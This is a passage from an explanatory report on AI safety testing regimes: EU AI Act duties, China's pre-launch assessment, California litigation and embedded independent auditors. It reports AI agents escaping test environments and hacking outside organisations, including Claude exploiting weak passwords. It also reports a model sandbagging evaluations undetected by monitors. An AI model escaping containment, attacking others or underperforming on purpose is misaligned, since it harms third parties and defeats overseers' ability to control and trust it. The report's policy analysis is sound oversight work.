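The complaint also contains information that SB 53 had not brought to light. According to IBTimes UK's report on the complaint, OpenAI itself counted more than 80 occasions on which agents escaped its control in tests. This is not a count of cyberattacks. Bonta's office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, which it could do whether or not the company decided that an event met the definition of a critical safety incident. Even so, according to the complaint, the full extent of the violations is unknown because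 of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified. A spokesperson told CBS News that, since the attack, the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address its models' misaligned behavior (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on either claim.

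## Legal duties to test in the European Union and China

The European Union and China require testing by law, whereas a developer can comply with a disclosure law such as California's by truthfully reporting that it used no outside testers. The European requirement covers the same severe dangers as the companies' own frameworks, but the law does not specify the tests. China's rules set exact sample sizes and pass marks, mostly to check whether a chatbot produces text that the government considers unacceptable.

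### What Article 55 demands

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the Union. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Article 55 of the Act requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". As part of this evaluation, the provider must conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

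Few standardized protocols exist for testing frontier dangers. Under the Act, European standards bodies are eventually supposed to supply them as "harmonised standards", and a company that follows one will be presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Until then, a developer might argue that it cannot breach a duty to follow protocols that do not yet exist.

That argument is weak, because Article 55 sets out how companies can comply before a harmonized standard appears. They may rely on an approved code of practice, and a company that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The duty to evaluate therefore applies now. A company would struggle to defend never having tested a model's hacking ability, or having relied on a benchmark its models had long since mastered, since such a test no longer reflects the state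 of the art.

Article 55 is much less useful for choosing between two serious testers. In the invented example, Company A allowed 10 attempts and Company B allowed 50. They could both have written down their protocol and followed it exactly. Neither number would violate Article 55, because it doesn't specify how many attempts a test must allow.

### How the code of practice fills the gap

In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models, drafted by independent experts. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called that chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models.

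Signatories must always assess four risk categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks their model might pose, such as threats to fundamental rights. These requirements go beyond what most companies had chosen to do, since few had named loss of control or manipulation.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the process. A company first tells the Commission that it has, or will have, a model with systemic risk. It must confirm its safety framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, then give an unredacted copy within five business days to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. During development, the company runs quick, often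 automated tests at points set in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. Before release, it must carry out a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, writes scenarios for each, tests the model, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and begins the assessment again.

BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the company must also send the AI Office a "Model Report" with its analysis before the model goes on the market. Unlike California's transparency report, the Model Report goes to officials, who see more than the public does.

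Under the code, each company still decides how much risk is acceptable. It must define and justify its own risk levels, describe the safeguards each level would require and estimate when its models will reach the next level. OpenAI and Microsoft could therefore both sign the code while keeping their different definitions of a dangerous biological capability.

The code's biggest improvement on the voluntary frameworks is the records it requires. A company must log each change to its framework and explain how and why it made the change. At least once a year, it must also review whether it has followed the framework and record any departures and the reasons for them. Such records could have helped settle the dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think, and the AI Office has the power to ask for them.

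The European Union's deadlines for reporting incidents are shorter than California's. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and two if its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Companies must also report break-ins that California's narrower definition may leave out.

### The code on elicitation and outside testers

The code's appendix on testing nearly addresses the case of companies A and B. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the rule and assesses eight developers against it, three of them Chinese. Signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimize the chance of understating what the model can do. The methods must also match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. Such methods include giving the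 model more computing time, better tools or extra training.

Company A would therefore have to explain why its attacker would stop after 10 attempts. This limits a company's choices, but two companies could still judge the attacker differently. The rule on deliberate underperformance is harder to satisfy. Signatories must minimize deception by the model during tests, but OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on purpose without its monitors detecting it.

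The code also requires outside evaluators, but the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exceptions. A company may skip outside evaluation if it can show, based partly on benchmark scores, that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could be important because evaluators are scarce. Under the first, a model could avoid outside testing partly because of its benchmark scores, even though two models with equal scores may behave differently in ways the benchmarks do not measure.

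Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, nevertheless told reporters in November that the AI Act obliges companies to use external experts to test a very capable model, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her view makes sense if outside testing has become part of the state of the art. Her statement also suggests that officials may expect companies that never signed the code to follow its main practices.

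### What signing gains, and what Meta must show

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta refused to sign. If Mistral has a model with systemic risk, it must now give the AI Office the kind of framework it promised in Seoul but failed to publish, though the public may never see it in full.

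Signatories get a known route to compliance and closer help from officials. EUbusiness reported that, in the first year, the AI Office planned to work especially with companies that followed the code. Under the Act, the Commission must also consider commitments made under the code when it sets the size of a fine. But under the code's terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

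Meta has the same duties under Article 55 but has to find its own way to prove that it meets them. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the code. It also warns that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta could use a different elicitation method from its rivals, but it would have to explain to the AI Office why its method was good enough.

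The code is an unusual voluntary commitment because a company that leaves it no longer has to complete the code's paperwork but must still obey the underlying law. By contrast, a company that withdraws from the White House accord has no federal duty to test.

### Powers and staff since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. The office still prefers to begin with technical talks and may use its formal powers when talks are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

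Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documents a company must keep and any further information needed to check compliance. If those are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its panel of scientists. The Act does not require every new model to pass a government test before release.

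The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials to ask for the model's weights, its source code and everything that the company's own employees can access. Officials can also make the company switch off logs of their activity, which would help keep the test questions secret so that a developer could not later train a model on them. METR and other outside testers have had to negotiate for access that the Commission can demand.

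If the Commission finds a problem, it can order a company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a breach. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than California's maximum for a violation.

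The AI Office has few people to do this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people. Two days later, Soares quoted a Commission official who said the office had 145 staff, including 38 on the AI safety team and 34 on the regulation and compliance team. The figures 36 and 38 probably refer to the same team. The Commission has proposed adding 38 employees, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

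A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, supports its testing work, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments. Until those are ready, officials will depend heavily on tests that the companies ran or paid for.

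### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. The legal news site Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had been sent requests. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Virkkunen had posted on LinkedIn about the Commission's enforcement of the Act on the weekend of 29–30 August, so Mondaq's date may come from her post.

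Virkkunen said in October that about ten of the 30 companies, the developers of the most advanced models, had received questions about safety, and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. The Act applies to foreign developers that offer their models in Europe.

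The safety questions covered how the companies used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models after release. Virkkunen also said the Commission had enclosed guidance on carrying out an outside evaluation. If the office sends every developer the same guidance and then judges their answers by it, the guidance could become a limited common standard before the official standards are ready.

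On Friday 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about agents that had escaped their test environments and attacked other organizations. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about changes to the companies' safety practices and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

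Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, three research and advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including evaluation results.

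The Commission received the two companies' replies on 24 November (KultureGeek, *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it plans to open formal proceedings against both in December or January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers. As of early December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings or fined either company.

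Proceedings would also create political difficulties. After the Commission announced in July that it was fining Google €890 million under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious retaliation. The Commission may hesitate to use its largest penalties even where the law is clear.

### Whether the Act covers accidents during testing

The EU AI Act may not make clear whether it covers a model that breaks out of a test environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market.

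Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from the "development" of a model with systemic risk, as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have little purpose if the duty began only at release. This counts against the companies' best argument, which is that the exclusion applies because the agents were in a test. Bloomberg's sources similarly described the Commission's possible case as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

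The argument for the exclusion is strongest for a model the company has never released, and weaker for one already on the European market, because its provider has continuing duties to manage its risks. Stan identified one of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack as Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, so when each model went on sale in Europe could matter a great deal.

The code requires outside testing to reduce risk, but a badly isolated test can itself cause harm. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic's three incidents happened during cybersecurity tests with Irregular, where a configuration error gave Claude real internet access in what should have been a simulation. Claude then broke into the systems of three organizations, partly by exploiting weak passwords. A full testing standard would need rules for containing the model during the test, which few comparisons of company frameworks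 consider.

### China's assessment before launch

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a provider to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice this includes chatbots open to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, runs the process and had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

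The measures do not describe the test. The national committee for cybersecurity standards did so in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed with the same general approach and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, so it is not compulsory by itself. But a company must pass the assessment to launch, and officials use the standard to judge the assessment, so in practice companies have little room to ignore it.

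TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and nine concern discrimination. The others cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of individual rights such as privacy, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive uses. The company must write its own banks of test questions and keep them up to date. These are the minimum requirements in TC260-003:

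| What the test checks | Size of question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000 questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | 90% of answers acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses harmful questions | 500 questions on 17 risks | 300 questions | 95% refused |
| Whether it answers legitimate questions | 500 questions | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |
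| Training data, checked by people | – | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | – | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |

The bank of 2,000 questions must include at least 50 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. People must check a sample of 1,000 answers, and the company must run separate checks of the same size with keyword filters and with automatic classifiers.

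The limit on refusals stops a company from passing the test by making its chatbot refuse every question about politics. The legitimate questions must cover topics such as China's political system, history and culture, as well as gender and health, so the model has to answer them in a way the authorities will accept.

A company may carry out the assessment itself or hire someone else. If it does the work itself, at least three responsible people, including its legal representative, must sign the report. The company then submits the results to the regulator's local office. Officials also test models themselves. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that they were putting batches of questions to models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba.

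### What the Chinese pass marks can measure

This is the closest thing to a common compulsory test for AI models. All companies must use the same sample sizes and meet the same pass marks, and a bad result can keep a product off the market. But each company writes its own questions, so one could pass with easier questions than another used. The regulator's own tests may help to catch this.

The samples are large enough to give fairly precise results. If 90% of 1,000 randomly chosen answers are acceptable, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 92%, far narrower than the interval for a hacking test with 20 tasks. Samples this large are practical because a person can write a history question in a minute.

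A model can also pass the test overall while failing completely on one risk. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 20 on some risk. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them, so a model that fails all ten loses only one percentage point. For the same reason, a 90% pass mark would be a poor rule for catastrophic dangers. A service that gives 100 offensive answers in 1,000 may be tolerable, but one that gives working instructions for a biological weapon even once may not be.

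The test also measures a service's answers to questions, whereas an evaluation such as OpenAI's cyber test of Astra measures what a model can do over many hours with tools and helpers. A model could answer every political question acceptably and still be able to break into a hardened browser.

### How far the Chinese rules reach frontier dangers

TC260-003 urges providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of models to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no question bank, sample or pass mark for these frontier dangers.

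The duty also starts late in a model's life, because the 2023 measures exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The assessment would not cover an agent that escaped from a Chinese company's internal test or a model that the company used only in its own research. The measures regulate services, so they also fit poorly with developers that publish a model's weights for anyone to download, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

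Later Chinese documents give these dangers more attention. In September 2025, the standards committee and partner bodies published version 2.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which covers loss of control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It proposes grading AI risks by how capable a system is, where people use it and how widely. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision for AI. The framework is guidance and the law's new article states policy, so neither requires developers to pass a specific capability test. Both provide a basis for such a test, and the assessment system already has the officials and the legal power to block a launch.

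### The two systems on the nine choices

| Choice | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Four fixed categories, plus others the company identifies | 31 risks, mainly of harmful content |
| Tasks | The company chooses | The company writes questions to set numbers and topics |
| Model version | Tests throughout development, with a full assessment before release | The service offered to the public |
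| Elicitation | State of the art, matched to likely attackers | No set number of attempts |
| Scoring and uncertainty | Scientific rigor required, but no common score | Fixed sample sizes, with no rule for the margin of error |
| Threshold | The company sets and justifies its own | Fixed pass marks |
| Tester | The company and usually an outside evaluator; the AI Office can also test | The company or a firm it hires, then officials |
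| Reporting | Framework and Model Report to the AI Office | Assessment report to the internet regulator |
| Consequence | More safeguards before release; officials can fine the company or withdraw the model | No lawful public launch without the assessment |

The European column describes the code, which a company like Meta may replace with measures of its own. The Chinese column describes TC260-003.

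The EU's rules are most specific about procedure, while China's are most specific about results. A European official can fault a company for leaving out a risk category, sending a report late or giving a weak reason for its choice of threshold. A Chinese official can reject a service because it scored 88% on a test, a much simpler decision that the company can predict by running the test first. Such a decision is possible because the regulator can say what an acceptable answer looks like. To judge a model's ability to help build a weapon this way, officials in either system would first have to decide which tasks represent the harm and how much success on them is too much.

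China checks a service before the public can use it, while the EU relies on the company's own assessment before release and can step in afterward. The AI Office has fewer than 40 people in its safety team, so it could not easily test every frontier model in advance even if the Act required it to. The European duty begins earlier in one respect, because a signatory must assess risks while it is training the model. Whether that duty has any force will depend largely on how the Commission treats the summer's escapes.

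## Independent audits of safety testing

In an independent audit, an outside body checks whether a company follows its rules or does what it claims to do. An auditor can examine records that the public never sees and do work that regulators such as the EU's AI Office have too few staff to do. The six signatories of the White House accord have until 31 December to hire an auditor. But people use the word "audit" for several jobs, and an auditor who can do one well may have no basis for doing another.

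### What an auditor can check

In a compliance check, the auditor compares what a company did with what its own procedure required. If a company has promised in its framework to run a new evaluation after each major update, as Google has, the auditor checks the dates in the test logs. The auditor needs access to records but doesn't have to judge what is dangerous. The main obstacle is vague wording, which gives the auditor nothing definite to check.

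In a retest, the auditor repeats the company's tests or runs others that measure the same ability. OpenAI arranged outside assessments of GPT-5's long-range autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. It describes such work as open-ended testing in which outside teams use their own methods.

Retests also need rules for how many attempts to make and how large a difference from the company's result counts as a failure. Suppose a company reports that its model succeeds at a hacking task on 4% of attempts, and an auditor sees five successes in 50 attempts, or 10%. If the company's figure is right, an auditor would see five or more successes by chance about 5% of the time, so the result is grounds for suspicion but not for an accusation. If the auditor saw the same 10% rate over 500 attempts, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

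In a safety judgment, the auditor decides whether the model is safe enough to release or to use inside the company. The public probably cares most about this question, but auditors have no agreed standard for answering it.

The invented companies A and B allowed 10 and 50 attempts per test run, and they reached opposite verdicts on the same model. At either company, an auditor would find that the staff had followed the procedure, and a careful retest would come close to the company's figure. To decide which verdict was right, the auditors would need a rule on the number of attempts that applied to both companies.

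Auditors can still judge safety without such a rule by examining a company's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe from its models automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists its evidence, which included five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Like a referee for a scientific journal, an auditor can expose a bad argument, but another equally qualified auditor might demand stronger evidence, and no rule sets how small the risk has to be.

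The tests also limit what an auditor can conclude. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings tested.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The company therefore shows the material to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions.

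Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with colleagues, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

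METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance. METR may tell the public whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they cover, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

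These terms are more generous than the ones Anthropic sought shortly before. On 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had softened in some of the talks. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, but a trade secret can also be evidence of risk. For example, a commercially valuable new training method could also be the reason a model learned to deceive.

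Anthropic gives evaluators one of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is at this level. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. METR has the highest level of access.

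Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, though it accepts that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that METR's access depends on Anthropic's continued consent, whereas a bank cannot remove its examiners because they work for the government. METR's earlier work had a similar weakness. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risks from AI agents they used internally. The companies had no right to approve the report, but any of them could have withdrawn without public notice.

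### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, too, promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other research groups. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers, Transluce examines the quality of tests, and Goodfire analyzes what happens inside a model as it works. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the announcements at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares the agreements' terms with Anthropic's.

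| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | No approval needed; redactions only in narrow, agreed categories |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Enough for a narrow review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; selected models, data and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information |
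| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in one large training run | Samples of saved models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Can publish findings; OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, tests and staff | Cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

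Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo is to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

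OpenAI decides which employees can speak freely with the assessors. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

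Mowshowitz points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This compliance check is the easiest kind of audit to do without a common standard. The long dispute over whether OpenAI applied its required safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex falls outside all four tasks. OpenAI still counts the agreements toward its promises under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It has a reasonable argument, because the accord calls for an outsider to assess controls, monitoring and detection, which parts of Apollo's and METR's work do.

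The arrangement was in dispute within three weeks. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was not providing the promised access and had interpreted the evaluation's entire scope as part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented an initial offer while talks were still under way. Chen said the assessors had the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers), along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side publicly identified a specific request OpenAI had refused. It also cites a Nightingale memo predicting that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach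 a conclusion.

Narrow access would be an especially serious problem for Apollo's third claim, because records from a single training run can't show whether models attempted subversion when employees used them for other work.

A lack of time also limits auditors. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days in total investigating at OpenAI's offices. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgment than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

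### Compulsory audits in Illinois and Congress

A law could replace these negotiations with a right of access. California and New York dropped compulsory outside evaluation from their laws, but Illinois kept it in Senate Bill 315. CSIS lists the bill as recently approved in a comparison that runs through June 2026, and describes its third-party evaluation requirement as a hard obligation. Unlike the California and New York laws, SB 315 also places duties on the evaluators. The bill is otherwise mostly similar to California's law, with the same thresholds for a catastrophe and the same deadlines for reporting incidents.

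The main federal proposal began as a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would require large frontier developers to hire licensed independent auditors every six months to check whether they were complying with their own safety plans. The auditors would have full access to company records, personnel and systems. A company that failed to comply could pay up to $1 million per violation per day, or about $180 million for a single violation that lasted from one audit to the next. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

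This would be a compliance check in which companies must give auditors access. It would end arguments about which employees an auditor may interview, but each company would still write the plan that the auditor checks, so a company with loose thresholds could pass the audit every six months. Licensing would control who may do the work but would not settle what counts as safe. The draft also proposed $300 million over three years for CAISI, about ten times its current annual budget. That money could pay for developing common tests.

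The most disputed part of the draft was federal pre-emption, under which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though states could still have regulated how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The office argued that the federal government could implement transparency, auditing and whistleblower standards better, with state attorneys general keeping the power to enforce them.

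Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called pre-emption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the focus on catastrophic risk but thought the draft offered too little protection to justify overriding the states. On audits alone, the draft would have been stricter than the laws of California and New York. Carson's objection is mainly about the future, because states could not have responded to new dangers until the ban expired. The federal audit rules would have expired at the same time unless Congress renewed them.

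The draft was then split into 11 bills. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July and sent to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill would require companies to publish information about their frontier models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by "independent verification organizations". In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

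Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. This would answer much of Carson's objection, and Illinois could keep any stricter audit rule. The rewrite would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. As of 1 December, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends in early January, so she may have to reintroduce hers in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

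### When the company chooses and pays its auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to go easy on it. Under the accord, each company picks its own auditor, and even under the June draft, companies would have hired their own, though only from among licensed auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor calls for rules on the profession, partly so that auditors who do the work properly aren't undercut by those who don't.

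Anthropic's evaluators differ in how they are funded. METR accepts no money from AI companies and relies on individual donors, philanthropic organizations and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter mentioned in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, evaluators argued that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it has a reason not to embarrass a partner. OpenAI hired Apollo as an outside organization, according to Infobae, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role there looks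 a lot like contract work.

Refusing a company's money removes only part of an evaluator's conflict of interest. METR still needs the company's permission for access, and could lose future access if it publishes a harsh report. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, does not solve this problem. He also finds that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs at AI companies and pending job offers, and that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

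These are reasons for suspicion, not evidence that METR, Apollo or anyone else has softened a finding. Meinke's public complaint about OpenAI is some evidence against softening, since an assessor concerned mainly with the next contract would probably have kept quiet.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether changing these incentives works comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting plants to choose and pay private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported them to the environmental regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

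The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly selected about half for the new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent technical staff visited a random sample of the plants soon after the auditors and took the same measurements again.
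- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports matched these re-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in chimney smoke. Re-checks showed the true figure was 59%. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new rules, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

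Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on a combined measure of air and water pollutants, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment cannot show precisely how much each contributed.

### What carries over to AI

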